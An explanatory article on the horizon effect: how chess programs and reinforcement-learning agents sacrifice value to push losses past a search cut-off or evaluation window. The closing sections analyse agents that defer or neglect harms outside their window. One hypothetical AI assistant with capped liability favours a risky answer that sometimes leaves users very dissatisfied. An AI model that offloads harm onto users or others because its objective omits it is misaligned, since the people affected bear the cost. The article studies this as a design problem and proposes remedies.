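# The horizon effect in search programs and learned agents

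## Game trees, rewards and the point where looking ahead stops

The horizon effect is an error that planning programs make when they look a fixed number of steps ahead and then estimate the value of the position they have reached. Typically, the program gives something up to delay a loss it cannot avoid. The delay pushes the loss beyond the last step of the search, so the estimate leaves it out and the sacrifice looks worthwhile. The computer scientist Hans Berliner named the effect in a 1973 paper on chess programs.

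Some payday lenders offer an everyday version of the same trade by letting borrowers pay a fee to delay the due date. In an example from *What does it mean to renew or roll over a payday loan?*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), someone borrows $300 and owes $345 two weeks later. The borrower can instead pay $45 to roll the loan over, but will then owe the original $300 plus another $45 after two more weeks. According to a separate CFPB release, after four months the borrower has paid $360 in fees and still owes the original $300. Someone short of cash may have no better option on the day. But a household budget that covered only the current two weeks would show $45 going out instead of $345, so rolling over would look like a saving of $300 every time.

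### Searching a game tree

A chess program chooses its moves by examining a game tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch that leads to a new position. Each reply branches again, and every line continues until checkmate or a draw. One move by one player is called a ply. Arthur Samuel introduced the word in a 1959 paper on machine learning. Marsland guesses in *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) that Samuel may have contracted "play" or had plywood in mind.

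To pick a move from the tree, the program usually assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. The procedure built on this assumption is called minimax. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, worked through a tree two plies deep. White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and each of the nine resulting positions has a score, with higher scores better for White. Black will pick the lowest score available, which is +1 after the first of White's moves, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White therefore plays the first move, which guarantees +1. Even if one reply to the second move led to a position worth +10, that move would still count as −7, because Black has no reason to choose that reply. In a deeper tree, the program works back from the last ply, taking the minimum where Black moves and the maximum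 where White moves.

If a program could search the tree to the end of every game, minimax would not have to estimate the value of any position. Every chess position is in principle a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and working back from the final positions would show which. But the tree is too large to search. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position and a game of 40 moves by each side, which gives around 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

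Alpha-beta pruning lets programs skip much of this work by abandoning a move as soon as one reply proves that the move cannot beat an alternative already examined. It arrives at the same value as full minimax. Marsland puts the average number of moves in a chess position at about 35, so a full search six plies deep has about 1.8 billion positions on its last layer. By his best-case formula, pruning cuts this to 85,749. This saving roughly doubles the depth a program can search, but the end of the game is still out of reach. The programmer therefore still has to set a maximum depth, which is the search horizon.

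At the search horizon the program needs a number to feed back up the tree, and no game result is available. It uses a static evaluation, an estimate of what the position is worth made without looking any further ahead. Shannon offered one as an illustration, which in a shortened notation reads:

f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's of one feature: kings (k), queens (q), rooks (r), bishops (b), knights (n), pawns (p), doubled, backward and isolated pawns (w), and legal moves (m). If White has a rook where Black has a knight, one more doubled pawn than Black and ten more legal moves, White scores 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 1 = +2.5. The program then treats the position as if the game had ended there with that result.

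The cut-off does less harm when this estimate is more accurate. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, an exact evaluation exists. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column holds an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a losing position. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches (01, 10 and 11) are an example. Because this evaluation is exact, a Nim machine that uses it can play perfectly by looking one ply ahead. Chess has no known exact formula, and Shannon held that an approximate one is meaningless in the middle of an exchange and applies only to relatively quiescent positions, in which no pending move will soon change the evaluation sharply. For example, if the search stops just after White's queen has captured Black's queen, the formula gives White nine extra points, although Black will recapture on the next ply.

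### Learning from rewards

Minimax requires the rules of the game and a way to calculate what each move leads to. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent instead improves by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which is negative when something bad happens. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

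"Over time" needs an exact meaning, and the return supplies it. If the rewards from now on are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward or penalty once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, successive rewards of +2, +2 and −10 give a return of 2 + 1.8 − 8.1 = −4.3, so a policy that leads to this sequence does worse than one that earns nothing. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* adds that γ can be read as an interest rate or as the probability of living another step.

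Many tasks are divided into episodes, each with a start and an end, after which everything resets. A game of chess is an episode, and so is one run through a maze. Some episodes end because of an event such as checkmate, others because the designer has set a time limit. If a time limit cuts the sequence above after its second step, the return becomes 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, and behaviour that scored −4.3 is now a success. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) points out that when an agent's task is to maximise reward over a fixed period, its objective does not extend past the limit. Such an agent may learn to take bigger risks as the end approaches.

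The value function assigns to each state the return that the agent can expect from there on under a given policy. In a game with no discounting, where a win gives a reward of 1 and anything else gives 0, the value of a position is the probability of winning from it. Like a static evaluation, a value function attaches a number to a state without playing the future out. Shannon picked the coefficients of his evaluation by hand, whereas a learning agent estimates values from the rewards it has collected. A learned value is therefore an estimate of the return as the designer defined it, and it omits any harm that the return leaves out, however much experience went into the estimate.

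### How far an agent looks and how much counts

People use "horizon" for two separate limits and easily confuse them. The search horizon is the depth at which a planner stops looking ahead and estimates the value of the position it has reached. The evaluation window is the period over which consequences count towards the agent's reward, score or rating.

A delivery robot might plan 5 steps ahead while its operators score it on a shift of 100 steps. Skipping a recharge saves time now but risks a flat battery later. If the battery would die at step 3, the plan includes the breakdown and the robot recharges. If it would die at step 30, the plan ends before the breakdown, so the robot drives on unless its estimate at the cut-off penalizes a low battery. Driving on is a mistake by the robot's own score, and a longer search could correct it. If the battery would die at step 130, the breakdown falls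 after the shift and doesn't affect the score. Even if the robot planned 200 steps ahead and predicted the breakdown perfectly, its score would give it no reason to recharge unless the operators changed what they count.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) makes the same distinction between an evaluation horizon, which is part of the problem definition, and a planning horizon, which is a setting of the algorithm. Either one can be expressed as a discount factor instead of a number of steps. A common rule of thumb converts a discount factor γ into 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 corresponds to about 100. With a discount factor, the cutoff is gradual. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away still counts for a little over a third of its size.

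A planner does best when the two limits match, provided its model of the world is accurate and computing time is unlimited. When the agent has had to estimate its model from limited data, Jiang and colleagues found that a shorter planning horizon can give better results even by the long-run measure, because long plans built on a poor model pick up its errors. They generated random problems with ten states and two actions, gave the planner between 2 and 20 observations of each action in each state, and scored every resulting policy with a discount factor of 0.99. Performance was best when the planner used a factor below 0.99, and the best factor rose as the data grew. A short search horizon is therefore sometimes sensible, and a gap between the two limits is not by itself evidence of a fault.

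Changing the evaluation window changes which behaviour is correct. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses once among three paths. Over five steps, the paths yield total rewards of 6, 0 and 0, so an agent that takes the first makes no calculation error. With no time limit and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the totals are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, and the first path is by far the worst.

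### Planning again after every step

A planner with a limited search horizon rarely carries out its whole plan. Engineers who control chemical plants and other machinery commonly use a method called model predictive control, which Bertsekas (2024) describes in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*. From the current state x₀ the controller looks for the sequence of ℓ actions that minimises

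g(x₀, u₀) + g(x₁, u₁) + … + g(x_{ℓ−1}, u_{ℓ−1}) + J̃(x_ℓ)

where g is the cost of taking action u in state x, and J̃ is a terminal value, an estimate of everything that will follow the cut-off. The controller carries out the first action, discards the rest and solves the problem afresh from wherever it has ended up. This is planning with a receding horizon: the cut-off always stays ℓ steps ahead. New plans can come very quickly. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use the example of a small drone whose trajectory planner runs about ten times a second. A chess program that searches six plies, plays one move and searches again after the reply works on the same pattern, and Bertsekas notes that the game program AlphaZero and model predictive control have very similar designs, each with a limited lookahead and an estimate at the end of it.

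Alternatively, the agent can plan up to a fixed end. With ten steps left, it plans ten steps ahead, then nine, and so on down to one at the last step.

A harm beyond the cut-off can still enter the plan later if the cut-off moves forward. Under a receding horizon of 5 steps, a breakdown due at step 8 enters the plan once the robot has taken three steps. It may then be too late to prevent the breakdown, but the planner may get another chance to postpone it. The same happens to the borrower who budgets two weeks at a time. The $300 comes back at every due date, and each time the borrower weighs $45 against $345. With a fixed end, a harm that falls after the last step never enters that episode's calculation, so postponing it past that step once removes it from the score permanently.

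An agent with a limit of either kind might neglect bad outcomes that lie past the limit, or it might defer bad outcomes by moving them past it. A robot that skips recharging because its battery will only go flat in the next shift is neglecting a harm, since it leaves the harm where it was. If the battery is instead going to fail at step 95, inside the evaluation window, and the robot strains its motor in a way that keeps the battery going until step 105, after the window ends, the robot has deferred the harm and done damage in the process. Deferral requires an action that shifts the harm, and the agent has to gain more from the shift than it loses. This behaviour is easiest to observe in chess, because anyone who suspects a pointless sacrifice can search the position a few plies deeper and check whether the loss was still coming.

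## The horizon effect in chess programs

Hans Berliner was the world correspondence chess champion from 1965 to 1968, and the chess software company ChessBase describes him as the first strong player to write a chess program. By the early 1970s he was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and chess programs had stopped getting much better. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program had soon earned a rating just below the median for human tournament players, and no program since then had stayed in a higher rating class.

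In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) argued that extending programs of this design could not bring them to master strength. One of his reasons was the horizon effect, which he traced to an interaction between the static evaluation and the rules that end the search. His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), expanded the paper into an opening chapter with worked positions.

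Berliner's account starts with the program's reliance on static evaluation at the search horizon. For the program, he wrote, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist". In his simplest example, a one-ply search stops in the middle of an exchange. White's queen takes a rook, which levels the material count, and the search ends before Black takes the queen.

Most programs of the time had a safeguard against this blunder. When the regular search reached its maximum depth, they played out the pending captures and evaluated the position that remained. This second stage, the quiescence search, would have found the loss of the queen. But it considered fewer kinds of moves than the regular search, and Berliner traced the deeper problem to the transition between the two stages. Sometimes a different order of moves pushes a threat out of the regular search and into the quiescence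 search. If the quiescence search does not consider threats of that kind, the program misses the threat and scores the line too highly.

### Earlier sightings

Berliner did not claim to have discovered the behaviour. He credited Christopher Strachey (1952), Greenblatt (1967), a 1970 paper of his own, and Atkin and colleagues at Northwestern University (1971).

Strachey, a schoolteacher, wrote a draughts program in his spare time for the Ferranti Mark I computer in Manchester. David Link describes the program in Resurrection, the journal of the Computer Conservation Society. It usually searched three plies ahead and counted one point for an ordinary piece and three for a king, a piece that has reached the far side of the board. Whenever the opponent was about to make a king, the program sacrificed all its pieces.

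This was probably because the program lost two points when an opposing piece became a king, but only one when it gave up a piece. Draughts players must capture when they can, so by offering a piece the program could force the opponent to use a move taking it. The program looked only three plies ahead, so this delay was enough to put the new king beyond its search. It then faced the same choice on the next turn. Strachey's remedy was to extend the search if one of the last two moves had been a capture.

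The phenomenon seems to have had a name in conversation before 1973. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* page quotes a 1971 conference panel at which Gary Boos, presenting a program called Mr. Turk, spoke of an "Ostrich Effect" in fixed-depth searches and said that even Northwestern's Chess 3.0 suffered from it. Berliner wrote that the complete phenomenon had never been named in the literature and that nobody had properly catalogued its causes. He catalogued them himself, dividing the effect into a negative and a positive form.

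### The negative effect: a trapped bishop

In the negative horizon effect, the program creates what Berliner called "diversions which ineffectively delay an unavoidable consequence". His standard example is a bishop that White cannot save.

The example is easier to follow in modern chess notation. A letter from a to h gives a square's column, counted from White's left, and a number from 1 to 8 gives its row, counted from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight. A move without a capital letter is a pawn move, and x marks a capture. So 1.Bb3 means White's first move puts a bishop on b3, 1...c4 means Black replies with a pawn move to c4, and exf6 means a pawn from the e-column captures on f6.

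A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4, and Black has another pawn on c5. If the bishop retreats to b3, the c-pawn moves to c4 and attacks it again, leaving it no safe square. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of his 1983 article for a German computer chess magazine, remarks that any human player sees immediately that the bishop is doomed. White can get only a pawn for it.

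A program that searches three plies and then checks captures also finds this at first. It tries 1.Bb3 c4 2.Bxc4 and reaches its maximum depth. Counting material here would put White a pawn ahead, but the capture check adds Black's recapture on c4. The program therefore correctly scores 1.Bb3 as losing a bishop for a pawn and looks for a better move.

It finds 1.e5. This pawn move attacks the black knight on f6, so Black has to respond. If Black takes the bishop anyway with 1...bxa4, White takes the knight with 2.exf6 and has a piece in return. Black does better to capture the pawn with 1...dxe5. White then plays 2.Bb3, and the three plies are used up. Black's threat to play ...c4 is as strong as before, but the pawn move now falls just after the search horizon:

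| First move | Ply 1 | Ply 2 | Ply 3 | Black's next move | Does the program consider it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.Bb3 | Bb3 | ...c4 | Bxc4 | ...bxc4, taking the bishop | Yes, because it is a capture |
| 1.e5 | e5 | ...dxe5 | Bb3 | ...c4, trapping the bishop | No, because it captures nothing |

After 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3, no sequence of captures wins the bishop, so the program scores the line as the loss of one pawn and prefers it to losing the bishop. The mistake comes from treating a position as quiescent when a quiet pawn move is about to win a piece, not from an error in legal moves or arithmetic.

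One move later, after 1.e5 dxe5, the program searches again, and 2.Bb3 c4 is now back within the three plies. White is a pawn down and the bishop is still trapped, but White can delay its loss again with 2.Rxd7, giving up a rook for a bishop. After 2...Nxd7 3.Bb3, the search again stops just before ...c4. Berliner had no doubt that a program would try this next. On Shannon's piece values the two options are tied, since giving up a rook for a bishop loses two points and so does giving up a bishop for a pawn. A program that rates bishops at even slightly more than three pawns will choose the rook sacrifice.

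Once again the bishop is no safer. Berliner reported seeing programs do this for five or six successive moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. Whenever the horizon moved far enough forward to include the pending loss again, the program could push the loss back beyond it with any forcing move that gave up less than the loss itself.

The delaying moves have to be forcing, because otherwise the opponent would carry out the threat. The chess programmer Robert Hyatt named checks and captures as the two most common kinds. In an example Hyatt (2006) posted on the Computer Chess Club forum, one side's queen is trapped and will be captured on the next move. That side gives check, which the opponent must answer before taking the queen. If the checks continue until the search reaches its maximum depth, the capture never appears in the line and the program counts the queen as saved.

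A somewhat deeper search does not necessarily help. Berliner used three plies only to keep the explanation short and noted that similar examples are fairly easy to construct for any depth. Marsland gives one that needs more than eight plies, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, and the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces it. White's bishop on a1 attacks Black's queen on g7 along the long diagonal. The queen cannot leave the diagonal because Black's king is behind it on h8. Black can, however, block the bishop with four pawns, one at a time: 1...b2 2.Bxb2 c3 3.Bxc3 d4 4.Bxd4 e5 5.Bxe5.

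Those moves take eight plies, and the bishop still attacks the queen after them. But the search stops on Black's turn. A capture check of the kind Berliner describes lets the side to move decline to capture, so the check never reaches White's capture of the queen. The program scores the line as losing four pawns but saving the queen.

### The positive effect: taking a gain too early

Berliner thought that other researchers had largely overlooked the second form, the positive horizon effect. In this form, a program takes a gain too early because the larger gain it could get by waiting lies beyond the search horizon.

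His clearest example involves a passed pawn, a pawn that no opposing pawn can stop from reaching the last row, where it can become a queen. White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn on d6, and Black has a knight guarding d7. A program searching three plies plays 1.d7. If Black leaves the pawn alone, it becomes a queen. If Black takes it with 1...Nxd7, White recaptures with 2.Nxd7 and has won a knight for a pawn.

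It then has to force checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which Berliner calls a formidable task. A much better plan was 1.Be5 followed by 2.Bd4. Black cannot prevent this, and it lets the pawn promote without giving Black a chance to trade the knight for it. On Shannon's values, winning a knight for a pawn gains two points, whereas promoting a pawn to a queen gains eight. But a three-ply search stops before the pawn promotes, so the evaluation counts it as an ordinary pawn. Berliner wanted programs to treat such a pawn like money in the bank and hold on to it until they had surveyed the ways of using it.

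Another of his positions shows the same haste with a less tangible advantage, control of an open column. White can open the column at the edge of the board by exchanging pawns with check, and then place a rook on it. A three-ply search scores this well because it ends with White's rook in sole control of the column. On the next move Black brings a rook to the other end, and most of the advantage is gone. White should place the rook first, since Black cannot stop the pawn exchange and White can open the column at any time. But when the program searches that order, Black's rook arrives within the three plies and the column looks contested. The program therefore exchanges pawns first, because Black's reply to that order lies beyond the search depth.

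Berliner's positive effect also includes gains that the program cannot keep at all. In one five-ply example, White would like a knight on the central square e5, but Black can drive it away at once. The program makes the knight appear secure by first exchanging a pair of pawns and then taking a rook, after which Black's bishop recaptures. These moves use up four plies, so the knight goes to e5 on the fifth, and Black's move to drive it away would be the sixth, which the program does not search. As a result, White commits itself to a pawn exchange that achieves nothing.

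The two forms are somewhat hard to separate in the knight example. Berliner's definition of the negative effect also covers diversions that make an unachievable consequence appear achievable, which describes the knight on e5 quite well. In both the knight and bishop examples, the program uses forcing moves to push an unwelcome reply past the cut-off, and a search that included the reply would expose the mistake.

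The passed pawn example is different because the gain of the knight is real, and searching that line further would only confirm it. Berliner said that the tree search is usually not at fault for an error of this sort, and that even a five-ply search could reasonably miss the right plan. The program lacks the knowledge that a better version of the gain may be available. If its evaluation recognised an unstoppable pawn and valued it accordingly, the program would have a reason to wait.

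### Drawing lost games against home computers

Home chess computers were on sale by the early 1980s, but they were still vulnerable to the horizon effect. Frederic Friedel, a science journalist who later co-founded ChessBase, made a hobby of exploiting this weakness. He explains in *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* that programmers were not always forthcoming about their progress, so he devised test positions to find out how individual programs worked.

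In one of Friedel's positions, Black will lose a rook but can win easily by letting it go. Modern programs find checkmate in 14 or 15 moves. According to Friedel, many older ones tried to save the rook by pushing pawns into the path of White's bishop (1...f6 2.Bxf6 e5 3.Bxe5 d4 4.Bxd4 c3 5.Bxc3). Black needed those pawns to win, and without them the game is a draw.

In another test, the human player deliberately tries to provoke the error. White has a king on g2 and a bishop. Black has a knight stuck in the corner on h1, next to White's king, and pawns that threaten to become queens. White loses by making the obvious move, taking the knight, because after 1.Kxh1 Ke5 2.Kg2 Kd4, Black's king supports the pawns and White cannot hold them back.

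Friedel instead played 1.Kf3, moving away from a free knight. His opponent was the CC Sensory 9, one of the most popular chess computers of 1983, set to level 3. The winning reply is still 1...Ke5, but the computer's search now found that White could return with 2.Kg2 and win the knight. To avoid this, it played 1...c4, offering a pawn to the bishop. After 2.Bxc4 Ke5, Black plans to answer 3.Kg2 with 3...Kd4, which appears to save the knight by attacking the bishop and is also a winning plan. White therefore moves the bishop out of reach with 3.Bg8. The computer again found the knight in danger and gave up another pawn with 3...b3. After 4.Bxb3 Kd4 5.Kg2, White wins the knight, and Black no longer has the pawns to win the game.

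White's first move works because it delays the loss of the knight. Friedel explains that with the king still on g2, the computer would have found too quickly that the knight was lost in every line, and would then have ignored it and won with its pawns. Moving the king one square away left the loss inside the search horizon, but close enough to the edge for a pawn sacrifice to push it out. A pending loss therefore harms a program's play most when it is near the horizon. If the loss is too close for any delaying move to hide, the program chooses sensibly among its remaining options.

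Friedel also borrows an illustration from a 1980 book by Julio Kaplan, a former world junior champion who wrote chess programs. A driver whose car has broken down at night walks towards a distant house with a small torch and comes to a high barbed-wire fence. The driver sees what looks like a gap behind a muddy puddle, wades through the puddle, and finds only a dent in the fence. The driver still has to climb the fence, and is now filthy. A stronger torch might have shown a gate a little to the left. Likewise, a chess program that uses its move on a useless diversion misses any good move it could have played instead. In the knight position, that good move was 1...Ke5, which would have won.

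These traps no longer work on modern programs. When Friedel republished the article in 2020, he wanted readers to play the rook position against a weak opponent, but the website's chess engine won it easily even with a thousandth of a second per move. In *Frederic's chess tales*, Friedel calls it "almost impossible" to trick today's computers with the horizon effect.

### Short sight, justified delay and sound sacrifices

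A program can lose material because it did not search far enough without showing the horizon effect. Berliner treats the inability to calculate long sequences as a separate problem, and his example is a combination that a former world champion played while facing 20 opponents at once. It begins with a queen sacrifice and forces checkmate nine moves later, 19 plies in all. Programs that searched about five plies could not have found it, but missing the win would not make them give anything away to hide it.

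In the negative horizon effect, by contrast, the program's search has already found the loss in some lines, and the program chooses a line in which the loss does not appear. A slightly deeper search can therefore produce worse play. In the trapped-bishop position, a program that looked only one ply ahead and then checked captures would find no problem with 1.Bb3 and could play it. It would lose the bishop for a pawn on the following moves, but it would have no reason to give up the e-pawn first. The three-ply program finds the threat and gives up the e-pawn to push the loss beyond its search depth.

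This may be why the programmer Amir Ban said, in a 1998 forum exchange quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, that horizon effects usually limit a program's strength more than its search depth does. Ban offered this as his judgement, without measurements.

Delay can also be reasonable. Marsland reserves the term horizon effect for delaying moves that unnecessarily weaken the position or give up additional material. If a player with a trapped queen gives one check before losing it, and the position is otherwise the same afterwards, the check has done no harm.

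Even a delaying move that worsens the position can be worth trying against an opponent who may make a mistake. Friedel's own 1.Kf3 was such a gamble. He admitted that it would not save the game against a human, but taking the knight also lost, so White risked nothing by leaving it and hoping for a mistake.

A program using ordinary minimax does not sacrifice material in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake, because it assumes that the opponent will always find the best reply. If White's 1.e5 were a deliberate gamble, the program would score the bishop as lost and choose the line in which Black was most likely to make a mistake. Instead, it scores the bishop as saved, and the score drops when Black plays 1...dxe5, even though the search predicted that reply. An ordinary oversight can also cause such a drop, but a program that repeatedly gives up material, scores a piece as safe and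 then scores it as lost again after the predicted reply is very probably postponing a pending loss.

Sound sacrifices are harder to recognise from the first few moves. The world champion's queen sacrifice looks far more reckless than giving up a pawn with 1.e5, and a five-ply search would score it as a disaster. To tell a sound sacrifice from a pointless one, one has to follow the game both with and without it until the threatened loss has either happened or been averted. If White retreats the bishop at once, White loses it for a pawn. If White plays 1.e5 first, White still loses the bishop for a pawn and loses the e-pawn as well, so the sacrifice gains nothing. If 1.e5 had opened an escape route for the bishop, giving up the same pawn would have been well worth it.

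The comparison can also stop too early. In Kaindl's position, someone who checked the first pawn sacrifice by looking six plies further would still find the queen on the board and another pawn available to block the bishop. The check has to continue until Black runs out of useful blocking moves.

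## When postponing a loss pays

In the trapped-bishop position, White's pawn sacrifice looked worthwhile because the program's estimate left out more than a pawn's worth of the coming loss. Similarly, delaying a loss looks worthwhile to any agent whose estimate leaves out more of that loss than the agent gives up to delay it.

### The undercount and the price of delay

Suppose an agent faces a pending loss of size L, which will fall inside its search horizon unless the agent pays c to move it outside. Once the loss lies outside, the estimate at the cut-off includes only part of it. The missing part is the undercount, e. Accepting the loss now scores −L, and delaying it scores

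−c − (L − e)

Delay has the higher score when −c − (L − e) > −L, which simplifies to

e > c

An agent will give up points to postpone a loss if its estimate then misses more of the loss than the points it gave up, however large the loss is. It will give up 2 points to postpone a loss of 1,000 if its estimate misses 3 of them, since −2 − 997 is better than −1,000. It won't give up 2 points to postpone a loss of 9 if the estimate misses only 1, since −2 − 8 is worse than −9.

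In the bishop position, the program's check of captures missed the whole 2-point loss, so e was 2. Sacrificing the e-pawn lost only 1 point, but sacrificing the rook lost 2, equal to e, which explains the tie.

If the estimate counts nothing beyond the cut-off, then e = L and the agent will give up anything worth less than the whole loss to postpone it. If the terminal value is exact, then e = 0 and the agent will give up nothing. Most evaluations fall somewhere between. If a chess program deducted 7 points for a trapped queen worth 9, the undercount would be 2, so the program would still give up a pawn to delay the capture, but not a knight. A better evaluation therefore reduces how much the program will sacrifice, but only a very good one stops it from sacrificing anything.

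An estimate can also overstate a loss. If the program deducted 12 points for the trapped queen, it would sacrifice up to 3 more points to have the queen captured before the cut-off, because the capture itself would lower its score by only 9.

The argument so far assumes that delay doesn't change the loss L, so an agent that gives up c to postpone it ends up with −c − L and has wasted c. If delay gives the agent a probability p of escaping the loss, the expected loss falls to (1 − p)L, and giving up c is justified whenever c is less than pL. The undercount is then the part of (1 − p)L that the agent's estimate leaves out.

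A postponed loss may weigh less in the agent's calculation because the search stops before reaching it, the agent's reward excludes it, or the discount factor shrinks it. All three causes can lead the agent to make the same sacrifice, but they need different remedies.

### Unseen losses come back

A chess program plans with a receding horizon, so a loss it pushes past the horizon reappears a move or two later. Suppose its queen is trapped, the estimate at the cut-off doesn't account for this, and the program has three forcing moves. One loses a pawn, one a knight and one a rook.

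| The program's move | Score if it delays | Score if it lets the queen go | Total lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a pawn | −1 | −9 | 1 |
| Gives up a knight | −3 | −9 | 4 |
| Gives up a rook | −5 | −9 | 9 |
| Has no delaying move left | none | −9 | 18 |

The program loses 18 points instead of 9. Each sacrifice passes the test when it is made, because the material already lost is missing from both options and so doesn't affect the choice. The condition doesn't limit the total loss either, so the program keeps sacrificing until it has no delaying moves left that give up less than the undercount.

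*Which nodes to search?*, David Eppstein's 1997 lecture notes at UC Irvine, describes the same spiral with smaller pieces. A program gives up pawns worth more than its trapped knight, and then loses the knight too.

By the program's own standards this is a mistake, and a deep enough search would correct it.

### Uncounted losses stay away

A loss isn't counted if it falls outside the evaluation window. Suppose a maintenance firm has to pay for any breakdown of a boiler before its contract ends on 31 December. The boiler will fail in November, at a cost of 100, unless the firm spends 10 on a patch that would keep it running until January. The patch cuts the firm's cost from 100 to 10, but it raises the total cost to the firm and the building's owner from 100 to 110.

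In the condition, e = L no matter how well the firm can predict the January breakdown. Better forecasting would even help it choose a patch that lasts just long enough. The delay also succeeds by the firm's own measure, since its accounts show a saving of 90 and the loss never returns to them. When a chess program postpones a loss, by contrast, its score later drops and reveals the mistake.

Designers of learning systems sometimes create such a boundary on purpose, because long tasks are hard to learn. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) shows that this can fail badly in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try things out for itself.

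In their construction, the agent passes through a chain of H + 1 states and chooses a greedy or a patient action at each. The greedy action earns 1 and the patient action earns 0. Both lead to the next state, but even one greedy choice sends the agent into a trap at the end of the chain, with a penalty of M. The learner maximises a truncated objective, which sums the rewards along the chain and stops before the penalty.

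With H = 9, ten greedy choices earn 10 points under the truncated objective and ten patient ones earn 0, so the learner learns the greedy policy. If M is 1,000, the full return is −990 for the greedy policy and 0 for the patient one. Since M can be any size, there is no limit to how much worse the greedy policy can be. More data would not help, because the learner is already maximising the truncated objective correctly.

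Nidadala and Guthi add a case in which the learner lacks the information to choose well. The agent's first action decides whether the episode ends with a reward of 1 or 0, but the training data consist of segments that begin after that action and stop before the reward. The segments look the same whichever action the agent took, so the learner cannot tell which was better, even with unlimited data.

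Truncating the objective does no harm if the truncated return ranks policies in the same order as the full return. That would hold in a task where every important consequence arrives quickly. The truncated return alone cannot be used to check whether it holds in a given task, because two policies may differ only in what happens after the cutoff.

Some evidence also favours shorter horizons. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained standard offline methods on hard simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps. The methods often stopped improving far short of solving the tasks. Park and colleagues attribute much of this to the way the methods estimate each state's value partly from the estimated value of the next state, which lets errors accumulate along the chain.

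In a task built to isolate the problem, the agent must pick the right one of two actions in every state of a long row, and any wrong choice sends it back to the start. One method updated its estimates one step at a time, while another used 64 steps of recorded rewards at once. As the row grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step method's performance fell faster than the 64-step method's.

This is consistent with the trap construction. The 64-step method sums 64 rewards and adds a learned value for everything that follows, so its objective still includes later rewards, and both methods would reach the same values if they learned perfectly. How much it undercounts depends on how accurate the learned value is. The learner in the trap construction has no terminal value, which fixes e at L.

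### Neglect and deferral

In the trap construction, the penalty always arrives at the last step. The greedy policy causes the penalty without accounting for it, but doesn't change when it arrives. This is neglect rather than deferral, which would mean moving a penalty from inside the evaluation window to a point after it.

The maintenance firm could neglect the boiler or defer its failure. If the boiler will fail in January unless the firm makes a repair costing 5, the firm saves 5 by neglecting it. This requires no skill or foresight, since a firm that had never thought about January would do the same. Deferral means patching a boiler that would otherwise fail in November, and the firm has to find a patch that is cheap enough and lasts long enough. An agent trained on a limited window can therefore be prone to neglect without ever deferring anything.

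Extending the contract to the end of February would distinguish the two cases. A firm that had merely neglected the January failure would now pay 5 to prevent it. A firm that had been deferring the November failure would look for a patch that lasts until March, and pay for the breakdown only if it found none cheap enough.

Records of many contracts could also help distinguish deferral from neglect. Breakdowns will become more common after contracts end even if firms only neglect the boilers, because firms prevent breakdowns before the end date and stop preventing them afterwards. Deferral adds the breakdowns that firms have postponed past the end date. The sign of deferral is that more boilers fail just after the end date than would have failed then without any maintenance.

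### Losses larger than the budget

The boundary beyond which losses stop counting need not be a date. A company that goes bankrupt cannot pay more than it has, so its owners may not bear the rest of a large loss. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents in this position. Their agent has a budget b that rises and falls with its rewards, and everything stops when the budget reaches zero. A reward of R therefore changes the agent's total by

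max(−b, R)

An agent with a budget of 10 bears only 10 of a loss of 100. Someone else bears the other 90, so the agent's own loss understates the total by that amount.

Their running example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining patience. A satisfied user is worth 10 points, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral. It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90% of the time and causes dissatisfaction otherwise. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which satisfies the user 95% of the time but leaves them very dissatisfied in the remaining 5%. With one round left and a budget of 10, limited liability reverses the ranking of the two answers:

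| Action | Expected reward | Expected reward with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 4.5 | 9 |

Raising the penalty for the worst outcome has no effect. If a very dissatisfied user counted as −1,000, the assistant would still lose only 10 and the extreme answer would still score 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer must reward outcomes that the harmful action cannot produce. Here, that means adding more than 8 points to the neutral outcome, so that asking for detail scores above 9. Rewarding satisfaction would not steer the assistant towards the moderate answer, because the extreme answer satisfies users slightly more often.

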